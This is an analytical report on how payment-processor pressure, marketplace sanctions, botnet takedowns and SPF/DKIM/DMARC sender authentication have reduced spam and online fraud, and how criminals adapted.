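A complaint required a completed test order, so shops tried to stop investigators from buying. Over the two years, fourteen pharmacy programmes telephoned the researchers to confirm orders. Others asked for identity documents or a prescription, or rejected buyers who looked suspicious. These checks also drove away real customers. After one programme began requiring photo identification from new customers in January 2012, an affiliate said only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Some programmes sold only to existing customers, which meant giving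 up more than 60% of revenue, judging by the repeat orders in the GlavMed and SpamIt ledgers.

Another weakness was that only a brand's owner could complain that a shop had no right to sell its product. Two programmes that sold software removed the complaining manufacturer's products but went on selling other companies' software, and they kept their merchant accounts despite repeated complaints. In 2012 several pharmacies began replacing brand-name drugs with generic versions, hoping to leave trademark owners nothing to complain about. They risked losing buyers who knew the name Viagra but not sildenafil. It was also unclear whether the tactic would work, because the card networks might have been able to act over patents instead.

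Shops also disguised their payments. In 2010 about 10% of pharmacy transactions carried the wrong code for the type of business. The share averaged almost 50% over the eight months before the researchers wrote *Priceless*, and nearly 70% in the last two of those months, with drug sales appearing as groceries or cosmetics. This would have weakened the proposed blocklist, which depended on accurate codes. One software seller took payments through the merchant account of a Spanish car rental agency. These arrangements tended not to last, because they broke the banks' rules whatever the shop was selling. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned of them, without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

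Some programmes that lost card payments tried money transfers, electronic cheques or cash on delivery. Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. One large pharmacy had received over 95% of its revenue through card networks, and its customers could easily find a competitor that still took cards.

### PayPal and attacks for hire

Researchers later tried a similar approach on "booters", websites that sell attacks which flood other people's sites or internet connections with traffic to knock them offline. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), by Karami, Park and McCoy, covers 23 booters that took payment through PayPal. The researchers monitored them for about six weeks, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal. PayPal investigated those accounts, looked for others itself and restricted the accounts it found, freezing any money in them. PayPal could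 do this directly, whereas Visa had to pressure a bank.

The average PayPal account lasted 7.8 days before the reports began and 3.1 days afterwards. Services were unable to take PayPal payments 63% of the time, up from 20%. Seven services shut down, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. One that closed said on its front page that its operators had been paying for servers with their own money because of PayPal's restrictions.

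The sample included only services that could take PayPal at least half of the time before the reports, so some decline was likely even without them, and there was no comparison group to show how much. But the share of services able to take PayPal fell from 70–80% to about half within a day or two, and later to as low as 10%, which is hard to explain by chance. These figures do not measure how many attacks the services stopped selling.

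PayPal accounts were much easier to replace than merchant accounts, and one booter used 22 new ones after the reports began. The campaign still worked because the researchers checked the sites every day and PayPal acted quickly on what they found. Operators kept opening PayPal accounts despite losing money in the old ones, which suggests that their customers found Bitcoin a poor substitute. Karami and colleagues warn that payments between criminals are harder to disrupt than those from ordinary consumers.

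### Cryptocurrency without a merchant account

Some spammers never needed card payments. In extortion spam, the sender threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret, often an invented one, unless the recipient pays in cryptocurrency. This requires no merchant account or acquiring bank, and the victim cannot dispute the payment. Someone who is frightened enough may put up with an awkward payment method that would deter a person shopping for pills.

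Some companies can still intervene when criminals are paid in cryptocurrency. Victims usually buy it from an exchange, and criminals who want ordinary money must find someone to convert it. Many criminals use stablecoins, digital tokens meant to match the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the issuer may be able to freeze them. In June 2025 the U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia asked a court to order the forfeiture of about 225 million USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin (*Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem*, 2025). Investigators had traced the money to thefts from more than 430 suspected victims, then frozen and seized it.

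Sanctions can reduce the use of a service even when no company can freeze anything. Tornado Cash is software that mixes users' cryptocurrency deposits to hide where the money came from. It runs on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency transactions. The United States imposed sanctions on it in August 2022. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) found that withdrawals overtook deposits that same week. Its pools on the Ethereum blockchain had held more than 200,000 ether and lost over two thirds of their value within 18 months. Balances kept falling even after the government partly lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The software kept working, so users probably left because they feared legal trouble or other harm. The balances do not show how many of those users were criminals, who presumably had less to fear from breaking another law.

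### The marketplaces behind online fraud

From 2025, governments acted against "guarantee" marketplaces, which supply online fraudsters. These marketplaces run mainly on the messaging app Telegram and hold a buyer's payment until the vendor has delivered. Vendors sell money laundering services, stolen personal data and ready-made websites for investment scams. The largest marketplace was Huione Guarantee, part of the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group. An associated company, Huione Pay, received at least $103 billion in cryptocurrency over its lifetime, according to Elliptic, a company that traces such payments.

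On 1 May 2025, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) named Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern". On 13 May, Telegram removed the channels of Huione Guarantee and a competitor, Xinbi. In October, FinCEN (2025) barred American financial institutions from holding correspondent accounts for Huione. Foreign institutions can use these accounts to make payments in the United States.

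Telegram's ban mostly moved the trade elsewhere. TRM Labs, a tracing company, reports in *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* that daily payments to a third marketplace, Tudou, rose nearly 70-fold. Xinbi soon returned to Telegram under its old identifier, and its daily payments rose by almost 90%. Daily payments to Huione Pay settled about 10% above their earlier level. Payments to Huione Guarantee rose from $30 million a day to $40 million and then fell back. TRM Labs points out that $30 million was half of the 2024 peak, but payments had already fallen to that level before the ban.

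Huione already had a stake in a replacement, Tudou. It had bought 30% of Tudou in December 2024, five months before Telegram acted, and then directed its vendors there, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports. Setting up a new Telegram channel was also much quicker than finding an acquiring bank. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson said in The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace Halts Telegram Transactions After Processing Over $12 Billion* (2026) that Telegram had taken no further action against such marketplaces after closing Huione Guarantee.

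Tudou largely stopped trading on Telegram in January 2026. Elliptic linked this to the arrest of Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, a conglomerate accused of running scam compounds. Cambodian and Chinese authorities had detained him on 6 January and sent him to China, and activity in Tudou's main cryptocurrency wallets fell sharply within days. Competitors took over the business again. In July, *Tudou Guarantee Successors Expand Cybercrime Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Flare had found other marketplaces growing rapidly since the closure.

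Xinbi was among those that gained. Its daily payments nearly doubled between May and December 2025, according to TRM Labs data cited by Infosecurity Magazine. The size of this market is uncertain because analysts have to work out who owns which wallets. TRM Labs puts Xinbi's total transactions at more than $36 billion, while Elliptic and the US government put them at about $24 billion. TRM Labs and Elliptic both sell tracing services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

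Reported losses did not fall either. Americans reported more than $20 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). That total includes many crimes unrelated to guarantee marketplaces, and part of the year had passed before the first action against Huione. It also doesn't show what losses would have been without that action.

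In 2026 the authorities also began to pursue the replacements. In June, FinCEN (2026) proposed extending its Huione rule to a company called H-Pay Service and to any "successor entity", which would make it harder to escape the rule by changing names. That month the Justice Department also seized a cloud computing account that Huione subsidiaries had used, according to The Block's *DOJ seizes Huione Group cloud computing account used to launder billions* (2026).

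Britain had imposed sanctions on Xinbi in March, and the United States followed on 9 September. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*, criminals had moved their business to Xinbi after the action against Huione. Xinbi had also prepared for trouble by moving vendors to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app, from about June 2025 and launching its own payment app, XinbiPay. The Treasury therefore also imposed sanctions on the developers of both apps.

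American investigators also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, with help from Tether, and obtained a warrant for Xinbi's Telegram channels. Its main channel was offline that day, according to *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026). These actions were closer to the software manufacturer's campaign than Telegram's single round of closures had been, because they targeted the marketplace, its money and its fallback services together. In response, Xinbi told users it would switch from USDT to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expected it to try to relaunch but thought the sanctions would make that "very challenging".

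## How much did botnet and hosting takedowns reduce spam, and for how long?

Disconnecting botnets' command servers cut the world's spam by roughly 60% in November 2008 and by about a third in March 2011. Spammers began to make up the loss within weeks by finding new servers or using other botnets. How long a botnet stayed inactive depended largely on whether its infected computers had another way to receive commands and whether its operators were still free to rebuild it.

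### How a botnet gets its orders

The malware on an infected computer regularly contacts a command server run by the botnet's operator. In a spam botnet, the server sends back a message template and a list of recipients. The malware finds the server through either a numerical internet address, which the programmer can write into the code, or a domain name. A domain name is more flexible because an operator who loses the server can point the name at a new one.

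When defenders disconnect a botnet's command server, the infected computers get no new instructions and stop sending spam. But the malware stays on them and keeps trying to connect, so the operator regains control of the botnet once it can reach one of his servers again. Defenders still target the servers because there are few of them, while the infected computers can number in the millions and most of their owners don't know anything is wrong.

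### The disconnection of McColo

In 2008 six major botnets had command servers at McColo, a hosting company in California. Spamhaus, which publishes widely used blocklists, had been warning about McColo for several years, but complaints achieved nothing. The Washington Post then investigated, using evidence from botnet researchers. According to Clayton's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), the findings went to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both dropped it as a customer, and McColo went offline on 11 November.

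Spam fell as soon as McColo went offline. Four days later, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, McColo found a reseller who put it back online through Telia, a European network company. The infected computers started sending spam again, until Telia cut the connection a few hours later. This is good evidence that the loss of the command servers had caused the fall. It also suggests that the botnets would have recovered within days if McColo had found a network willing to keep it.

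Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus measured about 60% and thought the lowest figures came from counting too late in the process. Mail servers that use a blocklist check it before they accept any message, so counts of only the messages that pass this check exclude most botnet spam, both before and after a takedown.

Suppose a provider is sent 1,000 spam messages, 600 from McColo's botnets and 400 from elsewhere, and its blocklist stops 95% of the botnet messages and half of the others. The blocklist lets through 230 messages while the botnets are running and 200 after they stop. Attempted spam falls by 60%, but spam that gets past the blocklist falls by only 13%. Spamhaus advised anyone who had seen delivered spam drop by more than 30% to start checking senders' addresses. The reasoning is sound, although Spamhaus had an interest in giving that advice.

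Spam began rising again after two weeks. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, cites Google data showing that it returned to its old level in the second half of March, four months after the disconnection. New hosting was not hard to find. Many of McColo's command servers had been at Intercage, another American host that had recently gone offline. Within days of McColo's closure, some of their functions were moving to Russia.

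Replacing the infected computers probably took longer. Operators could redirect malware that connected to a domain name to new servers, but Spamhaus expected that the gangs would have to infect many new machines with malware that did not rely on McColo's IP addresses.

Google's researchers also saw signs that some spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less spam, and that others were running theirs below capacity to attract less attention. An operator who limits output this way loses some income, but the next takedown removes less spam.

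### Which spam disappeared?

Clayton examined seven weeks of mail, spanning the disconnection, at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped clearly, while legitimate mail stayed fairly steady. Two of the provider's simpler defences also became much less useful. One, which rejected mail to nonexistent addresses, had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days, but afterwards stopped only about 50,000 a day. The other refused mail from blocklisted senders, and the number of messages it caught fell by a larger proportion than spam overall.

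Much of the missing spam had therefore been easy to block. Customers protected by these two defences would have noticed a smaller drop in spam than the headline figures show, although the load on the provider's machines still fell. But the provider used each defence for only a few customers. It was also still adjusting the blocklist, so Clayton had usable blocklist figures for only the first half of November.

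His figures for the provider as a whole show a smaller shift. Before the disconnection, an earlier check stopped between 32% and 56% of spam before it reached the content filters. Afterwards it stopped about 43%, near the middle of that range. The harder spam, which only the content filters caught, must therefore have fallen by roughly the same proportion as the rest.

In *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*, Mori, Esquivel and colleagues (2009) studied Srizbi, one of the botnets that lost its servers at McColo. Srizbi could reportedly send 60 billion messages a day. Its malware used its own network software, which opened connections with an unusual combination of settings, so the researchers could recognise an infected computer from the first packet it sent.

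To estimate how many there were, they compared the infected computers that contacted an American university and a company in Tokyo on the same day:

botnet size = (computers seen at A × computers seen at B) ÷ computers seen at both

If 120,000 computers contacted one site, 180,000 contacted the other, and 90,000 contacted both, the estimate would be 240,000. The researchers' daily estimates for April 2008 ranged from 210,000 to 275,000. The method assumes that contacting one site does not make a computer more likely to contact the other. If the same computers tended to have both sites on their mailing lists, the botnet was larger than the estimate.

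Srizbi sent 11% to 15% of the university's spam but 30% to 45% of the Tokyo company's, so its removal was bound to affect some recipients more than others. At a Japanese research site, spam was almost back to its earlier level by April 2009, while at the company it stayed at about half its peak for more than four months and had still not fully recovered in early May. But the company's mail records have a gap from August to December 2008, so something else in those months may have contributed to the fall.

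A second version of Srizbi's malware appeared in late October 2008, shortly before McColo went offline. Both versions stopped sending spam when McColo's servers went down. The second version returned about two weeks later, but the first did not come back during the study. Srizbi's operators therefore lost most of their old network, even though worldwide spam recovered. The new version spread less widely, possibly because Microsoft added Srizbi to its malware removal tool in February 2009. Mori and colleagues think the spammers moved to other botnets.

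### Seizing Rustock's servers

The operation against the Rustock botnet in March 2011 was more thorough. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* describes how the company sued Rustock's unknown operators, partly for abusing its trademarks in their spam, and obtained an order from a federal court in Washington state. Rustock's malware contained the IP addresses of its command servers. Microsoft had to act against all those servers at once to stop the operators from moving the botnet to new servers.

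On 16 March, investigators accompanied by US Marshals seized servers from five hosting companies in seven American cities, and the networks connecting those companies to the internet cut off the servers' addresses. Dutch police helped dismantle command servers outside the United States. China's computer emergency response team blocked the registration of domains that the operators could have used to regain control.

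Symantec measured a drop in spam from about 52 billion messages a day to 33 billion within a week, according to eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011). For March as a whole, the drop was only about 2%. Symantec attributed this to other botnets sending more spam, including Bagle, which also advertised pharmaceuticals and was now sending 8.31 billion messages a day.

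Neither figure measures the takedown's effect precisely. The monthly average understates it because half of March had passed before the takedown. The weekly drop of 19 billion is larger than the 13.82 billion messages a day that Rustock was sending when it went offline. Rustock's output had already fallen from 44.1 billion messages a day at the end of 2010, a larger drop than the takedown itself could cause.

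The effect on Rustock lasted longer than the effect on total spam. Its infected computers could no longer reach the addresses in their malware, and its operators could not register the Chinese domains. Microsoft also worked with internet providers and emergency response teams to help owners clean their machines, which the operators would then have to infect again. Brewster, in *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half*, reports that the number of infected addresses known to Microsoft fell 56%, from 1,601,619 in March to 702,860 in June. Some of those computers would have dropped out anyway as people replaced them, but Microsoft said the number had fallen much faster than after its 2010 takedown of another botnet, Waledac.

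*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) summarises a 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues that modelled how takedowns affected the spam leaving individual internet providers. Most takedowns had little remaining effect after six weeks. Those that included seizing equipment appeared to work best over the long term, although this may be partly because investigators prepare more carefully when they need a court order.

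### What backup channels did to takedowns

A botnet operator can prepare for the loss of his servers by giving the malware another way to reach him. One method is a formula that generates new domain names every day. The operator knows which names are coming, so he can register one and wait for the infected computers to try it, while defenders have to block every name. Later versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day, and a working group of companies and domain authorities had to register them all in advance. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the infected computers pass orders to one another, so there is no central server to remove.

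Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, in *Beheading Hydras* (2013), developed a way to find a botnet's backup means of control. They started with the botnet's known domains and searched records of past domain lookups for other domains that had pointed to the same machines. They then ran the botnet's malware in a test system that returned errors, as if the command servers had disappeared. They ran it once for a set time and once for twice as long.

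Malware without a backup kept trying the same addresses. Malware with a fixed list of spare domains tried those as well, but found no more when it ran for longer. If the longer run produced many more addresses, the malware was either generating names or contacting other infected computers. The researchers checked the method on 595 samples whose backups they already knew, and it classified 97% correctly. They then applied it to 45 botnets that were active in April 2013:

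| Backup channel | Botnets | What a takedown would require |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | Disable the botnet's current domains |
| A fixed list of spare domains | 17 | Find the spare domains and disable them too |
| Generated domain names | 2 | Work out the formula and get the registries to block the names |
| Peer-to-peer network | 1 | Disrupt the contacts between infected computers |

Nadji and colleagues concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 botnets by acting on domain names alone. This was a forecast, as nobody had carried out the takedowns. The botnets also came from a list that Damballa, a security company, tracked by domain name, so the sample probably underrepresented botnets that worked without domain names.

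The same paper reviewed three earlier takedowns. The 2011 operation against Kelihos, which had sent about four billion spam messages a day, shut down the botnet's known domains, but new versions soon appeared. The researchers think the malware's peer-to-peer backup may have helped the operators return.

A takedown could also fail when the malware had no such backup. In 2012 Microsoft took over the name servers for 3322.org, a Chinese domain service, to stop a botnet called Nitol. None of the 10,135 malware samples that Nadji and colleagues tested used generated names or peer-to-peer contacts, but the operation still missed most of the network. Other domains with known links to malware, hosted on the same machines, were receiving many times more lookups than the ones Microsoft had redirected.

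In the third case, a botnet built with the Zeus malware kit, Microsoft's action interfered with domains that other defenders had already taken over. The authors blame poor coordination and propose replacing separate court cases with a standing procedure that uses independent arbitrators. Criminals could also exploit weak points among the companies involved, as when the operators of Mariposa, a botnet of 600,000 computers, bribed a registrar to get some of their domains back.

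### Stopping home computers from delivering spam

Internet access providers can stop infected computers from delivering spam even while their command servers are working. A spam bot usually connects directly to the recipient's mail server through port 25, the numbered entry point that mail servers use to receive messages from one another. Home users rarely need to make such connections to other companies' servers, because their own provider's outgoing mail server normally delivers their messages. If the access provider blocks these connections, an infected computer can't deliver spam this way, whichever botnet it belongs to.

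A fairly small number of companies could have done much of this work. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) analysed about 138 million internet addresses that had connected to a spam trap between 2005 and 2008. Ten access providers accounted for around 30% of the addresses, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. Counting addresses only approximates counting computers, because providers reassign addresses and several computers can share one. But the researchers found the same patterns when they used daily averages or the amount of spam.

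Blocking port 25 did not always reduce spam for long. In various cases, van Eeten and colleagues saw spam fall briefly after a provider introduced the block, then return to its previous level within about a month because the bots had started sending through the provider's own mail server. Each bot sent too little to exceed the provider's limits, which made it hard to identify. But the spam now had to pass through a server the provider controlled. The provider also had more reason to deal with it, since other networks might blocklist that server and refuse legitimate mail from the provider's customers.

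Recipients could achieve something similar by using Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist to refuse mail sent directly from home connections. Mori and colleagues looked up the Windows computers sending spam to their sites in this list and found that about 90% had the kind of changeable address that providers usually give home customers.

Access providers were doing much less to clean the infected machines. One with over four million customers was contacting about 1,000 of them a month, though even a 1% infection rate would have meant 40,000 infected machines. The number of infected computers often differed a hundredfold between providers of similar size, which suggests that the worse ones could have done much more.

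### Emotet's ten-month absence

Emotet's operators used spam to infect computers and then sold access to them. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took control of the botnet, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* reports that the botnet had several hundred command servers. The police redirected infected computers to their own machines and later uninstalled the malware.

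Emotet returned in November 2021. Cisco Talos, a security research group, noticed that the command servers of another botnet, TrickBot, were instructing infected computers to install a new version of Emotet. A researcher quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot* pointed out that the takedown had not kept the criminals from obtaining the software used to build the malware. According to TechTarget, Microsoft had nearly eliminated TrickBot in a 2020 takedown, but its operators quickly restored its servers.

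Emotet's command servers were easy to replace. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* reports that their number rose from eight on a Monday to 14 by the end of Tuesday. Replacing the infected computers took months. Lumen, a network company, found that their number did not start growing substantially until January 2022. Vumetric cites Lumen figures showing that Emotet had infected about 130,000 computers since its return, compared with at least 1.6 million before the takedown, though the two totals may not cover comparable periods.

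### Operation Endgame

In May 2024 European and American police began Operation Endgame, a series of actions against the malware services that ransomware gangs use. The results show how well such services survive the loss of their servers, but they do not measure changes in spam, because many of the targets install other malware or steal passwords.

The police also tried to catch the people involved. They arrested four in the first round, according to Riehle (2024), in *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers*. The second produced 20 international arrest warrants, as Riehle (2025) reports, and before the third Greece arrested the main suspect behind VenomRAT, a program for controlling computers remotely, according to The Hacker News (2025). For the June 2026 round, Centrum.cz's *Operace Endgame rozbila zázemí tří malwarů, které kradly hesla nepozorovaně* notes that the authorities had announced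 no arrests. Security MEA's *Europol Launches Largest Ever Operation Against Botnets*, Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) supply the remaining figures in this table:

| Round | Main targets | Servers | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, SystemBC, Pikabot, SmokeLoader, Bumblebee, TrickBot | More than 100 | More than 2,000 |
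| May 2025 | DanaBot and others | About 300 | 650 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 | 20 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 | 142 |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 | 257 |

Several targets recovered. DanaBot had resurfaced by November 2025, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. The Dutch police's *Operation Endgame* announcement of June 2026 described StealC and Amadey as "taken down again". Five months later, the police acted against another 102 StealC servers.

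The June action was still broader than most earlier takedowns. Different criminals developed Amadey, which breaks into computers, and StealC, which steals passwords from them, but Microsoft found that the two relied on the same infrastructure. It sued people involved with both under an American law against organised crime. Attacking linked services together should make it harder for one to revive another, as TrickBot revived Emotet.

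Microsoft also identified more than 18,000 infected computers and cut them off from the criminals. In the first two weeks of May, it had linked Amadey and StealC to over 140,000 infected computers. The server seizures may have cut off many of the others, but criminals could regain control of any computer that still carries the malware. Most of the published figures come from the police and companies that took part, and they measure what the operation removed, not how long it stopped the criminals or what it cost them to start again.

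Peer-to-peer botnets can take much longer to disrupt. Sality, one such botnet, gave its operator access to as many as a million computers at its peak. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* reports that Europol had supported work against it since 2017. On 31 August 2026, after weeks of preparation, US-led investigators redirected the infected computers' traffic away from the criminals' systems, so the operator could no longer send orders.

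## How does sender authentication work, and what can it stop?

Sender authentication lets a receiving mail server check whether a domain's owner authorised a message sent in that domain's name. It relies mainly on the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards. Together they can stop a criminal from sending mail that appears to come from a bank's domain. The criminal can still buy a different domain and send authenticated spam from it, but mail servers can then count that spam against the domain's reputation.

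### Why anyone could claim any sender

Email travels between servers by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The sending computer connects to the recipient's server, gives a sender's address in the MAIL FROM command, names the recipient and transmits the message. The message also has its own From line, which contains the address the recipient sees. The two addresses are like the return address on an envelope and the letterhead inside. They can differ for good reasons, for example when a company hires a mailing service that handles undeliverable messages for it.

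The receiving server can check whether the recipient has a mailbox there, but the original email protocol, SMTP, gave it no way to check the sender. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) points out that SMTP does not restrict what a computer may put in MAIL FROM, the sender address it gives the receiving server. An infected home computer could therefore use a bank's address both there and in the From line that the recipient sees.

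Engineers added authentication in separate documents so that existing mail systems would keep working, according to the internet policy site CircleID. This allowed the checks to be introduced gradually, but also meant that receivers could not treat missing authentication as proof of forgery, because many honest senders had not adopted it.

### What the domain owner publishes

All three standards use the domain name system (DNS), the public directory in which computers look up web and mail servers. Normally, only a domain's owner, or somebody acting for the owner, can change the domain's entries, so a receiving server can rely on those entries to learn what the owner permits.

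SPF, the Sender Policy Framework, dates from 2003. The owner publishes a list of the computers allowed to send the domain's mail. Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck (2025), in *Lazy Gatekeepers*, give this example:

`v=spf1 +mx a:puffin.example.com/28 -all`

The first term identifies the record as SPF. The second permits the servers that receive the domain's mail to send it as well, and the third permits a block of 16 internet addresses that includes puffin.example.com. The final term means that no other computer may send for the domain. An owner who is less sure of the list can end it with `~all`, which marks other senders as doubtful. The receiving server takes the domain from MAIL FROM, looks up that domain's list and checks whether the connecting computer is on it, without looking at the From line.

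DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, uses a digital signature. The sending server calculates a short code from the message's text and some header lines, then signs that code with a private key. The signature names a domain, and the receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records to check the signature. If the signature is valid, somebody with the private key signed the message and nobody has changed the signed parts since.

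The domain that signs a message doesn't have to be the author's. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes a signature as a claim to "some responsibility" for the message, which a company that only relays it can also make. A valid signature from an unrelated domain therefore doesn't show that the From line is genuine.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the From line. A message passes if SPF or DKIM succeeds for a domain that matches the one in the From line. By default, two domains match if they belong to the same organisation. For example, foo.example.com matches news.example.com but not foo.example.net (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). The domain's owner can instead require the two domains to be identical.

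Receivers can have difficulty telling which domains belong together, because two unrelated companies can both have domains ending in .co.uk. Receivers used to consult lists of such endings. Under the new version of DMARC, they instead look for a DMARC record at the sender's full domain name and then at shorter versions of it. They make at most eight lookups, so that a criminal can't overload a server with extremely long domain names.

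The owner's DMARC record also states what receivers should do with messages that fail:

| Policy | What the owner is telling receivers |
|---|---|
| `none` | No preference |
| `quarantine` | Treat the message as suspicious |
| `reject` | Treat the use of the domain as invalid |

The record can also give an address for reports. Herr and Levine recommend that receivers send owners at least one summary a day of the mail they have received in the domain's name. These summaries can reveal a forgotten server or an outside mailing company that the owner has not authorised properly. Owners therefore usually start with `none` and correct such mistakes before asking receivers to act on failures. Receivers can also report individual failures, but most refuse because the reports could expose private mail.

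The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a new DMARC specification on 20 May 2026 and put it on its formal standards track, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The previous version, from 2015, was only informational.

### A genuine message and a forgery

Suppose a bank owns bank.example and has published these records:

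| Record | Where receivers find it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | `bank.example` | `v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 -all` |
| DKIM key | `mail1._domainkey.bank.example` | `v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=` followed by the public key |
| DMARC | `_dmarc.bank.example` | `v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@bank.example` |

The bank sends a customer an alert from one of its permitted computers. A criminal then sends her a forged alert. He owns the domain deals.example and has set up SPF and DKIM correctly for it, but he puts the bank's address in the From line.

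| | Genuine alert | Forged alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sending computer | 192.0.2.5 | 203.0.113.77 |
| Domain in MAIL FROM | bank.example | deals.example |
| Domain in the DKIM signature | bank.example | deals.example |
| Domain in the From line | bank.example | bank.example |
| SPF result | Pass for bank.example | Pass for deals.example |
| DKIM result | Pass for bank.example | Pass for deals.example |
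| DMARC result | Pass | Fail |

The genuine alert comes from one of the 16 addresses in the bank's SPF record, and its signature matches the bank's public key. Both checks pass for bank.example, the domain in the From line, so the message passes DMARC, which requires only one of the two.

The forgery also passes SPF and DKIM, because the criminal is entitled to send and sign mail for deals.example. It fails DMARC because deals.example does not match bank.example. The receiving server finds `p=reject` in the bank's record and can refuse the message. If the criminal had put bank.example in MAIL FROM as well, SPF would have failed, because his computer is not on the bank's list. He could not have forged a valid bank.example signature without the bank's private key.

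### Forwarding and mailing lists

Legitimate mail can fail the same checks. Suppose the customer gave the bank her university alumni address, which forwards everything to her real mailbox. The university's server is not on the bank's SPF list, so the forwarded alert fails SPF. Some forwarders put their own address in MAIL FROM, but SPF then passes for the forwarder's domain instead of the bank's. The DKIM signature usually stays valid because the university has not changed the message, so the alert still passes DMARC. For this reason, Herr and Levine require domains with a `reject` policy to sign their mail with DKIM.

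A strict SPF record can still cause servers to reject a message with a valid signature. Some servers check SPF before they receive the message and refuse it if the check fails, so they never check the signature. The refusal doesn't appear in the DMARC reports that would have alerted the domain's owner to the problem.

Mailing lists are worse, because they often add a label to the subject line or a footer to the text, and either change can invalidate the author's DKIM signature. The list's server is not on the author's SPF list either, so the message then fails DMARC. If a subscriber's mail server rejects enough of these messages, the list software may assume her address no longer works and unsubscribe her.

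Herr and Levine therefore advise against a `reject` policy for domains whose users might post to mailing lists. A domain owner who still wants one should first spend at least a month on `none` and then at least another month on `quarantine`. The standard also forbids receivers from rejecting a message solely because of the owner's policy. A receiver with no other evidence must treat the message as suspicious instead.

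Herr and Levine doubt that this advice will change much, because few receivers make any allowance for forwarded mail. Mailing lists have adapted by replacing the author's address in the From line with the list's own address or an altered version of the author's. Their messages then pass DMARC, but subscribers no longer see the author's normal address.

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to keep legitimate mailing-list messages from being rejected. When a mailing list receives a message, its server records whether the message passed authentication, adds the list's footer, and signs both the record and the altered message. The footer invalidates the author's DKIM signature, but the subscriber's server can check the list's record that the signature was valid on arrival. If it trusts the list, it can accept the message.

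A spammer can run a server that falsely reports that a message had a valid signature. ARC would prove which server made the report, but not that the report was true, so receivers had to work out which of thousands of forwarders to trust. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) reports that in ten years nobody managed to build an internet-wide reputation system for forwarders. The receivers that used ARC kept lists of forwarders they trusted. ARC also identified who had handled a message, but not what they had changed.

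Adams and Levine's April 2026 draft, a proposal to the IETF and not a final decision, recommends abandoning ARC for mail between unrelated organisations. They expect some of ARC's ideas to reappear in DKIM2, a successor to DKIM that is still in development. DKIM2 is also meant to fix a weakness in DKIM that lets someone who obtains a validly signed message send copies to other people without breaking the signature. Its signature would cover where each message came from and where it was going.

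### Authenticated spam

Authentication shows which domain is responsible for a message, not whether the recipient wants it. Herr and Levine state that passing DMARC does not make a message safe or desirable. If the owner of deals.example publishes correct records and sends a million pill advertisements with deals.example in the From line, every one can pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC, because they really do come from that domain.

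A phisher can also register a domain that looks like the bank's, such as bank-alerts.example, and send authenticated mail from it. Or he can put the bank's name in the display name, the free text beside the address, without forging the address itself. DMARC doesn't cover these display name attacks, which Herr and Levine say are increasingly common. It also doesn't check the part of an address before the @ sign, so mail from an employee's hijacked account can pass as genuine company mail.

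*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) found that a DMARC pass was a poor way to tell phishing from legitimate mail at a sample of organisations. In January 2020, 10.4% of phishing messages passed DMARC, but fewer than half of legitimate messages did. The results were similar in October 2020 and January 2021. Authentication results were the least useful of the features tested for telling the two kinds of mail apart.

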